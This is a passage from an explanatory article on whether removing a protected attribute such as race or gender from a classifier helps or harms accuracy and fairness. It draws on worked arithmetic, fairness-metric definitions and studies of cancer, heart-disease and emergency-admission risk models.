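# When removing a sensitive attribute's influence from a classifier makes it less accurate and less fair

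## What removing a protected attribute means, and what counts as backfiring

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. In machine learning, a training program fits the rule to past cases with recorded outcomes. The fitted rule gives each new case a score, usually an estimate of the chance that the outcome will occur, and the classifier flags every case that scores above a threshold.

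Records about people often contain a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender or age that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions. Designers who want a fair classifier often start by preventing it from using that attribute. This sometimes works, but sometimes it makes the classifier less accurate and widens the gaps between groups.

### Why designers leave the attribute out

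People remove protected attributes partly because of an old intuition that a decision-maker who does not know someone's race cannot hold it against them, and partly for legal reasons. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of discrimination that American law targets. Disparate treatment means deciding about people because of a protected attribute, either openly or through a neutral-looking rule adopted for its effect on a group. Disparate impact means a practice that falls disproportionately hard on a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

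A model that never receives race as an input appears safe from a charge of disparate treatment, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that people often recommend blindness for that reason. Blindness does not give the same protection against disparate impact, which concerns results. US lenders have long faced both demands. With some exceptions, they may not ask for or consider an applicant's race, but they also had to show that their decisions did not discriminate.

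The federal government has withdrawn much of the second demand. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), told agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), from the congressional auditor GAO, gives July 21 as the effective date. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Two organisations sued over the credit rule on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*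 (2026). Unless they win, federal credit regulation will restrict a model's inputs much more than its outcomes. That makes blindness more attractive to lenders and gives them less reason to check whether it backfired.

### Proxies

Computer scientists doubted early on that deleting a protected attribute would make a classifier fair. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called this approach "fairness through blindness" and explained that it is defeated by redundant encoding, which means that other data reveal the deleted attribute. They wrote that removing the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had found that the stated preferences of his male friends revealed it. Redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives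 there, similarly uses location as a stand-in for the attribute.

Five years later, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used the now-standard name, "fairness through unawareness", and dismissed the idea as ineffective in a single sentence. Surveys still agree. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says that unawareness reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient, since a feature such as location can carry the same information as the protected attribute. Unawareness is nevertheless still one of several formal definitions of fairness, and *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) lists it beside definitions that compare individuals, groups or subgroups.

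A proxy is a permitted input that correlates with a protected attribute and so carries information about it. Often no single input reveals much about the attribute, but a combination does. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how much the rest of the data reveals by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from it. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC for gender was 0.93 in Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income, and 0.998 in a collection of chest X-rays. For race in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, it was only 0.69. Deleting the gender column from Adult therefore removes little of the information about gender, and chest X-rays have no gender column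 to delete.

### Where designers can intervene

The simplest way to remove a protected attribute is to drop it from the list of inputs. This turns a group-aware model (trained with the attribute as an input) into a group-blind one (trained without it). The designer may also drop the attribute's strongest proxies. When the input is a text or an image, the equivalent is to edit the content by deleting the words that reveal a person's gender or masking part of the picture.

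A neural network also converts its input into an internal representation, a long list of numbers from which it computes the answer. Representation erasure alters those numbers so that nobody can recover the attribute from them. In an early version from 2013, Zemel and colleagues tried to remove group membership from the representation while keeping enough information to classify similar people similarly.

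The last place is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make small. Ordinarily it counts errors. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give examples that add a penalty, roughly of this form:

λ × (error rate) + (1 − λ) × (difference between groups in positive predictions)

At λ = 1, training only minimizes errors. As λ falls towards 0, it gives up accuracy to reduce differences between the groups. Computing the penalty requires everyone's group membership, so a model that won't use the attribute to make predictions may still need it during training.

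These interventions differ a good deal in strength. Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, separate unawareness, where the attribute is merely absent from the inputs, from a much stricter condition that they call decorrelation:

P(X | A = a) = P(X | A = b)

Here X stands for the inputs and A for the attribute, and the equation requires the inputs to have the same distribution in both groups. Some banks want something like this so that the team building the models can neither see nor deduce the sensitive data, which a compliance team holds. On three public datasets, Lazri and colleagues found that a classifier already subject to fairness constraints usually kept its accuracy when it used decorrelated inputs.

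### Removing influence and equalising outcomes

A group-blind model gives the same score to any two people whose remaining inputs match. This does not determine how often it flags each group. If the inputs met the decorrelation condition, the model would flag both groups at the same rate, and its accuracy would be limited where the groups really differ in how often the outcome occurs. But when the data contain proxies, a group-blind model can still flag one group twice as often as the other.

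Hiding a protected attribute from a model can do harm, because the right way to interpret the other inputs sometimes depends on the attribute. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues give an extreme case in which one input predicts the outcome perfectly, but a positive value means yes in the majority group and no in the minority group. The most accurate rule that ignores group membership gets every member of the majority right and every member of the minority wrong. Two separate rules, one per group, would make no mistakes. Some models would still fail if given group membership. A single linear rule applies the same weight to the input in both groups, so it cannot beat coin-flipping in both at once.

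Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race than those students deserve. Only a model that uses race as an input can learn that these students earn better college grades than one would expect from their letters, and adjust its predictions for them.

On the other side, removing information about a protected attribute can help when the recorded outcomes are themselves prejudiced, because a model can apply a prejudice to one group only if it can distinguish the groups. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult's training data as low earners, then tested the resulting models on unaltered records. Although the models did not receive gender as an input, the gap between men and women in the share of real high earners correctly identified grew from 8 percentage points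 to 21. In the COMPAS data, where proxies for race are weak, relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group produced no significant change in the gap. When the researchers removed the features most correlated with gender in Adult, the false labels did less damage to fairness.

The effect of removing an attribute depends on whether it was correcting a misleading input or passing on a skewed record. Partial removal can make a model less accurate without making it fairer. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), removing gender and race did not make the models more equitable, and on the Adult dataset, where highly correlated features were also removed, every classifier performed worse.

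### Measuring performance and fairness

We can tell whether an intervention backfired by counting its results. For example, a hypothetical screening programme covers 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and anyone it flags gets a medical scan. The illness affects 400 people in A and 200 in B, so the base rates, meaning how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group, are 40% and 20%. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that making the classifier blind to group membership changes the results only for group B.

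| | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either model | 320 | 80 | 120 | 480 |
| Group B, group-aware model | 140 | 60 | 140 | 660 |
| Group B, group-blind model | 132 | 68 | 172 | 628 |

Accuracy is the share of people the model classifies correctly. The group-aware model gets 1,600 out of 2,000 right, or 80%, and its accuracy is also 80% within each group. A model that flagged nobody in group B would be 80% accurate there too, so that figure is weak evidence that the model works well for group B.

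Error rates are more informative. The false negative rate is the share of real positives that the model misses, which is 20% in group A (80 of 400) and 30% in group B (60 of 200). The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags, which is 20% in A and 17.5% in B. A model satisfies equalised odds when both rates are the same across groups. Hardt and colleagues proposed this standard and a looser one, equal opportunity, which in a case like this requires only equal false negative rates.

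Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, regardless of who is ill. The group-aware model flags 44% of group A and 28% of group B, so it misses parity by 16 points. One standing objection to the measure is that a perfect model would also miss parity, because it would flag exactly the 40% of group A and 20% of group B who are ill. Another is that a model can meet parity by selecting people accurately in one group and poorly in the other, as long as it flags the same share of each.

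A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that among people given a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 turn out to be ill. Calibration can be checked for everyone together or for each group separately. A proper test needs the scores, which the table leaves out, but the flags hint at the problem, since 73% of the flagged people in group A are ill, compared with 50% in group B.

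One might hope to satisfy all of these at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that in general one cannot. They asked for calibration within each group, together with a version of equal error rates for scores: ill people should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should healthy people. The conflict takes only a little algebra. Write p for a group's base rate, y for the average score of its ill members and x for the average score of its healthy ones. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

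p = p·y + (1 − p)·x

and, rearranging, x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same as well. The only escape is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Approximate versions of the conditions run into an approximate version of the same limit.

The public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, was a conflict of this kind. Critics showed that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true, and some such conflict was unavoidable because the groups had different base rates of rearrest and the predictions were imperfect.

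### Four possible results

The bottom row of the table shows the model without the protected attribute. It misses 68 of the 200 ill people in group B, so the false negative rate there rises from 30% to 34%. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, and the gap in false negative rates grows from 10 points to 14. This is a double loss, meaning that both predictive performance and a stated fairness measure get worse.

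There are three other possible results. Accuracy and fairness can both improve, accuracy can rise while the gap widens, or accuracy can fall while the gap narrows. Most designers think they are making that last trade-off. Some of the narrowing may come from levelling down, where a gap closes because predictions get worse for the better-off group or for everyone. In the example, the original 10-point gap would vanish if the model missed 120 ill people in group A instead of 80, but nobody in group B would be better off.

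Whether removing the attribute counts as backfiring also depends on the fairness measure. The blind model flags 30.4% of group B where the group-aware model flagged 28%, so the demographic parity gap shrinks from 16 points to 13.6. Someone using parity would report a modest loss of accuracy and a gain in fairness, even though the blind model found 8 fewer ill people in group B and sent 32 more healthy ones for scans.

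For a programme that hands out care, the false negative rate is surely the better guide, because the harm falls on the people the programme misses. If a flag led to jail, the false positive rate would be better. Both rates, however, depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. If the records are suspect, as arrest records are when police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the error rates are suspect too. Demographic parity does not use recorded outcomes, and Ceccon and colleagues consider it especially relevant where reliable ones are hard to get.

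## Cancer risk models with race left out

Doctors use cancer risk models to decide who should have an earlier scan, an extra test or closer follow-up. Many of these models take race as an input, and since about 2020 a movement within American medicine has pressed to remove it. A designer who removes race can predict much of the effect with simple arithmetic.

### How pooling distorts a risk estimate

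Suppose that 80% of patients belong to a group in which 4% will develop a certain cancer, that the other 20% belong to a group in which 8% will, and that none of the model's other inputs separates the two. A group-aware model gives the first group a risk of 4% and the second a risk of 8%. A group-blind model has to give everyone the same number, and the number that best fits the records is the average:

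0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%

Researchers check predictions like these by dividing the number of cancers a model predicts by the number that occur. This expected-to-observed ratio is 1 when the predictions are right on average and below 1 when they are too low. The blind model's ratio is exactly 1 over all patients together, so an overall calibration check would not reveal a problem. But the ratio is 4.8 / 4 = 1.2 in the first group and 4.8 / 8 = 0.6 in the second.

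If a clinic offers scans to people whose risk exceeds 5%, the aware model selects the whole second group and the blind model selects nobody. Out of 1,000 patients, 48 will develop the cancer, and a clinic using the blind model misses the chance to find 16 of them early. Lowering the threshold to 4.5% doesn't help much, because the blind model then selects all 1,000 patients, including 800 whose real risk is below the threshold.

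Small groups fare worst, because the average is close to the majority's risk. The ratio would be 0.75 if the second group made up half of all patients, but about 0.53 if it made up 5%.

Real models have other inputs, some of which are proxies for race. The race-blind estimate is still a weighted average of the groups' risks, but each group's weight is its share of the patients with the same other inputs. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, used this rule to turn published race-aware calculators into race-blind ones. If the proxies revealed everyone's race perfectly, the weights would be 0 and 1, and leaving race out would change nothing. The damage from leaving race out therefore depends on how much risk still differs between groups after accounting for the other inputs, and on how poorly those inputs reveal race. *Algorithmic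 Bias in Lending* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain miscalibrated credit scores.

### Advanced breast cancer

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of US mammography registries, publishes a calculator that estimates a woman's six-year risk of advanced breast cancer from her age, race and ethnicity, family history, past biopsies, body mass index and breast density. Advanced here means an invasive cancer of stage II or higher, diagnosed within a year of an annual mammogram or two years of a biennial one. Official US advice is a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74, but women whom the calculator places at intermediate or high risk might consider annual mammograms or extra imaging.

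Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, refitted this model without race and ethnicity and compared the two versions. Their data covered 931,186 women, about 3.3 million mammograms from 2005 to 2017, and 1,870 advanced cancers. The results for women screened annually were as follows.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
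|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-to-observed ratio, with race | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected-to-observed ratio, without race | 1.28 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Women at intermediate or high risk, with race | 3.4% | 58.5% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Women at intermediate or high risk, without race | 10.2% | 24.1% | 13.8% | 18.9% |

The ratios of 1.00 don't show how well calibrated the race-aware model would be for new patients. Logistic regression, the method behind this model, automatically matches the predicted total to the real total in every group that has its own term, at least on the data that the researchers used to fit it. Kerlikowske and colleagues describe testing on held-out data for the AUC but not for calibration. The 0.61 is much more informative. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.53 to 0.70, and fitting could not remove it without an input that separates Black women from the rest.

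The pooling calculation comes close to reproducing that number. Black women accounted for 9% of the annual screens and developed advanced cancer at a rate of 0.083% a year, about twice the rate among White women. A model with no useful inputs would have predicted the overall average, about 0.044%, for every woman, and the ratio of predicted to observed risk for Black women would have been about 0.53. The model without race predicted 0.051% for them, so weight, breast density and the other risk factors together closed less than a fifth of the gap between the overall average and Black women's observed rate.

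Among Black women who later had advanced cancer, the share the model had placed at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. Among Asian women, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%. The annual data contain 192 advanced cancers in Black women and 72 in Asian women, so these changes amount to roughly 53 more missed cancers among Black women and 8 fewer among Asian women. Women screened every two years showed a similar but weaker pattern, with a ratio of 0.74 for Black women.

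Removing race barely changed the AUC, which fell from 0.682 to 0.677 overall and rose slightly among Black women, from 0.653 to 0.656. This is expected, since the AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. If removing race lowers every Black woman's estimate by about the same proportion, their order stays the same, and so does the AUC within that group. A team that compared only the AUCs might well conclude that race was unnecessary.

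If fairness is judged by calibration, removing race makes the model both less accurate and less fair. The blind model ranks women's risk slightly less accurately, and its estimates are wrong in opposite directions for Black and Asian women. However, the gap in false negative rates shrinks. The race-aware model missed about 25% of the advanced cancers in Black women and 94% of those in Asian women, a gap of 69 percentage points. The blind model missed about 53% and 83%, a gap of 31 points. If fairness means equal false negative rates, removing race made the model fairer, even though it more than doubled the share of advanced cancers missed in Black women, the group with the highest risk.

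Calibration seems a better guide here than equal error rates. The race-aware model misses most cancers in Asian women because few Asian women reach the risk cut-off. Finding the same share of their cancers as in other groups would mean offering Asian women extra imaging at a level of risk too low for anyone else to get it. Because calibration and equal error rates conflict, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved, a doctor who wants to treat equal risks equally needs calibration.

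The race-aware model also has a drawback for Black women. Advanced cancer is rare, and even in the high-risk category the average six-year risk is below 0.9%, so nearly all of the women either model selects will not develop it in that time. Including race means suggesting annual mammograms or extra imaging to over half of Black women instead of about a quarter, and more imaging brings more false alarms and needless biopsies. Kerlikowske and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but did not measure the harms or determine where the cut-offs should be.

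### When a wrong estimate changes a decision

A badly miscalibrated risk estimate does no harm if the patient would have received the same advice anyway. Coots and colleagues examined this for three established calculators, which guide decisions about preventive drugs for heart disease, preventive drugs for breast cancer and scans for lung cancer. As expected, the race-blind versions were miscalibrated. They underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. Yet the recommendation would have been the same with or without race for 98% of people for heart drugs, 97% for breast cancer drugs and 95% for lung scans.

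People whose advice did change tended to lose little. The researchers count the benefit of treating someone who has the disease as 1 unit and subtract c units for treating anyone, sick or not. Treating a person with risk r is then worth r − c on average, so the right threshold is c, where treatment and no treatment are equally good. In the earlier example with a 5% threshold, each of the 200 people in the second group loses 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 units when the blind model leaves them untreated, for a total of 6 units. If their risk had been 5.2%, the blind model would still have left them all untreated, but the total loss would have been 0.4 units.

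In the real data, including race added 0.49 units per 10,000 people to the race-blind model's 11 for breast cancer, and 1.76 to its 158 for lung cancer. The gain did not exceed 17 per 10,000 in any racial group for any of the diseases.

The gains from including race were larger when the researchers assumed a shortage. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get heart drugs, the cut-off would be far above the risk level at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so a person wrongly left out would lose a lot. Including race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of about 533. For breast cancer, the gain stayed small even under a shortage.

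These figures depend on the race-aware calculators being right, and they don't transfer easily to the advanced breast cancer model. In that model, leaving out race moved about a third of all Black women out of the intermediate and high categories. The cut-offs were also percentiles of predicted risk (the 75th and the 95th), so we can't assume that women near them have little to lose. Coots and colleagues are surely right that one should count changed decisions and their consequences, but the count depends on the disease and the cut-off. For lung cancer, an earlier study cited by Kerlikowske and colleagues found that removing race made more Hispanic and Asian people, and fewer Black people, eligible for screening.

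### When family history predicts cancer in only one group

Pooling goes wrong because two groups have different risks. A blind model can also go wrong because the same answer to a question means different things in different groups. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this with colorectal cancer and the routine question of whether a close relative has had the disease.

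Their data came from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which began recruiting people in twelve southeastern states in 2002, mainly through community health centres. The sample contained 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, of whom 69% were Black and the rest White. Over ten years, 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of White participants developed colorectal cancer. Even so, a smaller share of Black participants reported a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%), and a larger share said they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). Other studies have also found that White patients' records cover family history more fully.

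The researchers used odds ratios to measure how well the answers predicted cancer. An odds ratio of 2 means people who report a family history have twice the odds of cancer of people who don't, and a ratio of 1 means the answer doesn't help predict cancer. After adjusting for age, the ratio was 1.74 for White participants and 0.98 for Black participants.

They then built two models from the risk factors in a US government calculator. The blind one had no race input. The aware one had a term for Black race and another that allowed family history to count differently for Black participants. Setting the odds for a White participant with no reported family history at 1, the aware model gives these relative odds when everything else is equal:

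| | No family history reported | Family history reported |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

A report of no family history indicates lower risk for White participants but is uninformative for Black participants, whose relatives' illnesses may have gone unrecorded. The race-blind model has to apply a single ratio, 1.26, to everyone. This understates the importance of a family history for White participants. It also treats a Black participant's "no" as a sign of lower risk, and so underestimates risk for most of the Black participants in the study.

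Both models were weak. On the held-out half of the data, the aware model had an AUC of 0.613 and the blind model 0.606, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among Black participants, the AUC was 0.611 with race and 0.608 without, a tiny but statistically significant difference. Among White participants, it hardly changed. As with breast cancer, removing race had a clearer effect on calibration and on who would be screened first. The blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black under the blind model and 74.4% under the aware one. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample, so the blind model underrepresented them in the top half even though they had more cancer.

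Zink and colleagues call uneven reporting of family history an important contributor to this pattern, and their results held up when they added income, education and insurance to the models or coded the "don't know" answers differently. But the aware model changed two things at once, and the term for Black race probably caused most of the change in ranking. Over 90% of participants reported no family history, and within that group the model raised Black participants' odds by a factor of 1.38. If each unreported family history raised the odds by a factor of 1.80, nearly half of these Black participants would need to have one to explain the whole increase, which is hard to believe when 8.4% of White participants reported one. The researchers attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. The study gives good evidence that family history predicts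 risk differently in the two groups, but the pooling effect probably explains most of the shift from 66.1% to 74.4%.

If the groups differ only in risk, adding one term for race corrects the model's average prediction for each group. If an input is less reliable in one group, the model also needs to give it a different weight for that group. Zink and colleagues suggest that unreliable inputs are widespread, because people with little access to care tend to have sparse medical records, which make them look healthy.

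### Recurrence after colorectal surgery

All three teams above cite *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) in the debate over leaving race out. The study followed 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, after colorectal cancer surgery between 2008 and 2013. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

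The researchers built four models. The first left race out. The second included race and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let race modify the weight of every input, and the fourth consisted of four separate models, one for each group. The researchers tested each model on patients not used to fit it, and counted anyone with a predicted risk above 5% as needing close follow-up. According to the abstract, including race "improved model predictive performance among racial and ethnic minority patients" and made the model fairer on several measures, but the paper's tables only partly support this.

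| | Without race | With race | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all patients | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap in AUC between groups | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| False negative rate, all patients | 7.2% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| Largest gap in false negative rates (points) | 8.9 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Largest gap in false positive rates (points) | 5.6 | 17.8 | 24.1 |
| Net benefit, all patients | 65.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |

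The best evidence for including race is again calibration. The researchers measured it with a slope, which is 1 when differences in predicted risk match the real differences between patients. For Black patients, the slope was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it. The slope of 1.51 means the predictions were too close together, too high for patients at low risk and too low for patients at high risk.

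Much of the remaining evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. Overall AUC was the same with and without race. Adding race narrowed the gap in AUC between groups, but no group's AUC rose. The gap narrowed because the AUC for Black patients, which was the highest of any group in the model without race, fell from 0.79 to 0.76. It is odd to count this levelling down as a gain for minority patients.

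Adding race lowered predictions for White patients and raised them for the others, which at a fixed threshold trades one kind of error for another. The false negative rate rose from 3.1% to 7.9% among White patients. It fell from 12.0% to 9.2% among Hispanic patients, from 10.0% to 1.6% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, and slightly among Black patients. Given the number of recurrences in each group, that means about ten more missed recurrences among White patients and about ten fewer among all other patients combined. The false positive rate rose in every minority group, including from 64.4% to 81.9% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients.

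Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one score. Each recurrence among the flagged patients adds to the score, and each false alarm subtracts a penalty set by the 5% threshold. The result is a percentage of what a perfect model would achieve. The model without race scored slightly higher overall and higher for White and Black patients, while the model with race scored higher for Hispanic patients and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely without a model would have scored 67.5%, higher than all four models.

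Removing race made the model both less accurate and less fair only on the calibration measure. This differs from the breast cancer study partly because the groups' risks were closer together, and partly because the 5% threshold flagged about three quarters of all patients, so most would get close follow-up under any model. The researchers chose that threshold because they thought a missed recurrence was much worse than an unnecessary test.

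### Why separate models did worse

If leaving out group membership makes a model worse, training a separate model for each group may help, as it did in the extreme case from Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues. With unlimited data, separate models could never do worse than a shared one, because each could be identical to it.

Khor and colleagues had limited data, and their separate models had a lower AUC than the blind model in every group. For both Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, the AUC was 0.72 with the blind model and 0.68 with the separate models. The researchers attributed this to small samples. There were 490 Asian and Pacific Islander patients, about 60 of whom had a recurrence. The patient characteristics listed in the paper would need about 17 weights in each model, and training used only four fifths of the patients at a time, which leaves about three recurrences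 for each weight. Some characteristics were also rare. Only nine Asian and Pacific Islander patients and nine Black patients were known to have cancer growing along their nerves. If two or three of the nine in a group happened to relapse, a separate model would fit its weight to that coincidence. A shared model estimates the same weight from all 97 such patients.

This is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data that don't recur in new patients. Overfitting makes predictions too extreme, which usually shows up as a calibration slope below 1. In the model that let race modify every input, the slope was 0.83 overall and 0.58 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. The separate models gave similar results.

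The models' false negative rates were around 8% to 10% in every group, mostly because the rate for White patients rose from 3.1% to 8.4%. The small gap between groups is therefore weak evidence in their favor. Khor and colleagues warn against choosing a model that performs equally poorly for everyone.

A model that shares most of its weights across racial groups and adds a few terms for race needs much less data than separate models do, and it can still correct an average that is wrong for a whole group. Zink and colleagues took this approach by letting race modify only the weight of family history, and they had over 50,000 Black participants with whom to estimate that adjustment.

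### The case for removal

People who want race out of these models don't usually deny that it correlates with disease. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the best-known statement of the case, accept that designers had a defensible logic for adjusting for the correlations they found. But they argue that a designer should first know what race stands for in the particular model. They say it rarely stands for genetic differences, because human genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. More often, they argue, the differences between groups reflect racism, or "the experience of being black in America rather than being black itself." A calculator that builds such a difference into its output can lead doctors to see an injustice as a fixed fact about the patient's body.

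Asking for race on every medical calculator may well reinforce any belief doctors already hold that Black people's bodies are different. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Examining the History, Consequences, and Effects of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts described how Samuel Cartwright, a physician writing in 1851, used lung measurements to argue that Black people had weaker lungs and that forced labour was good for their health. Lung tests were still corrected for race when Roberts spoke. She called race a political category that has biological consequences because of social inequality. Jennifer Tsai, an emergency physician, cited a 2016 study in which a significant number of medical students and doctors believed that Black people have thicker skin or less sensitive nerve endings.

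The categories are also crude. Vyas and colleagues ask how a doctor should enter a patient from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic, or one with a white mother and a Black father. Race terms have sometimes directed care away from people who needed it. For example, equations for kidney function made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race caused a model of emergency admissions to miss more Black and Hispanic patients.

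Vyas and colleagues also criticised two breast cancer calculators, one of them from the consortium that later built the advanced cancer model, because they gave nonwhite women lower risk estimates, which might discourage close screening. Both calculators predict breast cancer of any kind. Coots and colleagues point out that Black women in the United States develop breast cancer less often than White women but die of it at a 40% higher rate. Including race therefore lowers a Black woman's score in a model that predicts any breast cancer but raises it in one that predicts advanced breast cancer. The older calculators may have predicted the wrong outcome accurately, in which case the remedy is to predict a better outcome.

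The economist Charles Manski replied to the movement to remove race from clinical risk models in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). He argued that a model needs only a statistical association to predict illness, so it doesn't matter whether race is a biological category or a cause of the disease. Some patients may be offended when asked their race, but they might still accept the question if the benefit to their health were large enough. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) repeats this reply and adds that advocates of removing race have not explained why a social category should be unfit for prediction.

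This is correct as a point about prediction, and the breast cancer results support it. It doesn't fully answer the worry about entrenching false biology, because that worry is about what doctors come to believe after years of using such tools, which none of the three cancer studies measured. Vyas and colleagues would not ban race outright, either. They ask whether the evidence for an adjustment is robust, whether a plausible mechanism justifies it, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequities. The advanced breast cancer model does well on the last question because it directs more attention to the women most likely to be diagnosed late.

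### Replacing race with better inputs

Many advocates would rather replace race than delete it. If neighbourhood, income or access to care explains a difference between groups, then a model with good measures of those things shouldn't need race. In the pooling calculation, better inputs shrink the remaining difference in risk.

Heart disease is the leading example of removing race from a risk model. In March 2026, new American guidelines replaced an older race-based calculator with the PREVENT equations, which leave race out. LaShyra Nolen, a resident physician, welcomed the change in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) and wrote that the science seemed to become more accurate without race. But the new equations also use data from about 6 million people, while the old ones relied on studies that enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990. The new equations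 also add kidney health and other inputs. Any of these changes could account for the improvement.

Better inputs may not fully make up for leaving race out. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The researchers estimated that dropping race from their model would lower the predicted risk for a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points. The other inputs evidently accounted for most, but not all, of the 15-point difference.

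In *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study*, Scott, Terry and Gu (2026) matched 11,617 women who had had breast cancer with 34,810 who hadn't. When they replaced race and ethnicity in the risk model with an index of local deprivation and three surveys about the women's neighbourhoods, the share of cancers among the 20% of women with the highest predicted risk changed by less than four percentage points. They concluded that neighbourhood measures may be able to replace race.

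The result is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.62, so there was little performance to lose. Because the researchers chose how many women with and without cancer to include, the study can't show whether the predicted risks would be right in the general population, which is where the other breast cancer model failed. On the relative measure of calibration that they could use, replacing race improved the predictions for Black women in three of the six subgroups and worsened them in the other three. About two thirds of the women had not answered the neighbourhood surveys. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, using race as one of the variables, so their race-free model still had some information about race.

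## Emergency admissions and kidney function without race

A cancer registry records an illness, but many other medical datasets record decisions about care, such as admitting a patient or ordering a scan. If those decisions treated groups differently, leaving race out may help, much as removing gender-linked features helped after Ceccon and colleagues falsified some women's income records.

### When the records contain decisions

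Suppose emergency patients come from two equally large groups, and 40% of each group need a hospital bed. Doctors admit everyone in group A who needs one, but only three quarters of those in group B. The recorded admission rates are then 40% for A and 30% for B. If nothing else separates the groups, a group-aware model trained on these records predicts those same rates, and a group-blind model predicts 35% for everyone.

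Measured against the records, the aware model is perfectly calibrated, while the blind model's estimates are too low for group A and too high for group B. Measured against real need, which a test on the same records can't reveal, the aware model is right about group A and 10 points too low for group B, while the blind model is 5 points too low for both. Pooling made the cancer models' estimates worse, but here it halves the underestimate for group B and so reduces the unfairness to that group. It also levels down, because group A's estimates become less accurate.

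*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, published in August 2026, may describe a real case of this kind. Researchers at McGill University used data from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department from 2011 to 2019. They trained two neural networks to predict whether the hospital would admit each patient, using what staff knew on arrival, including the main complaint, age, vital signs and a rating of urgency. One network also received the patient's race. They repeated the training 50 times to average out chance differences between runs.

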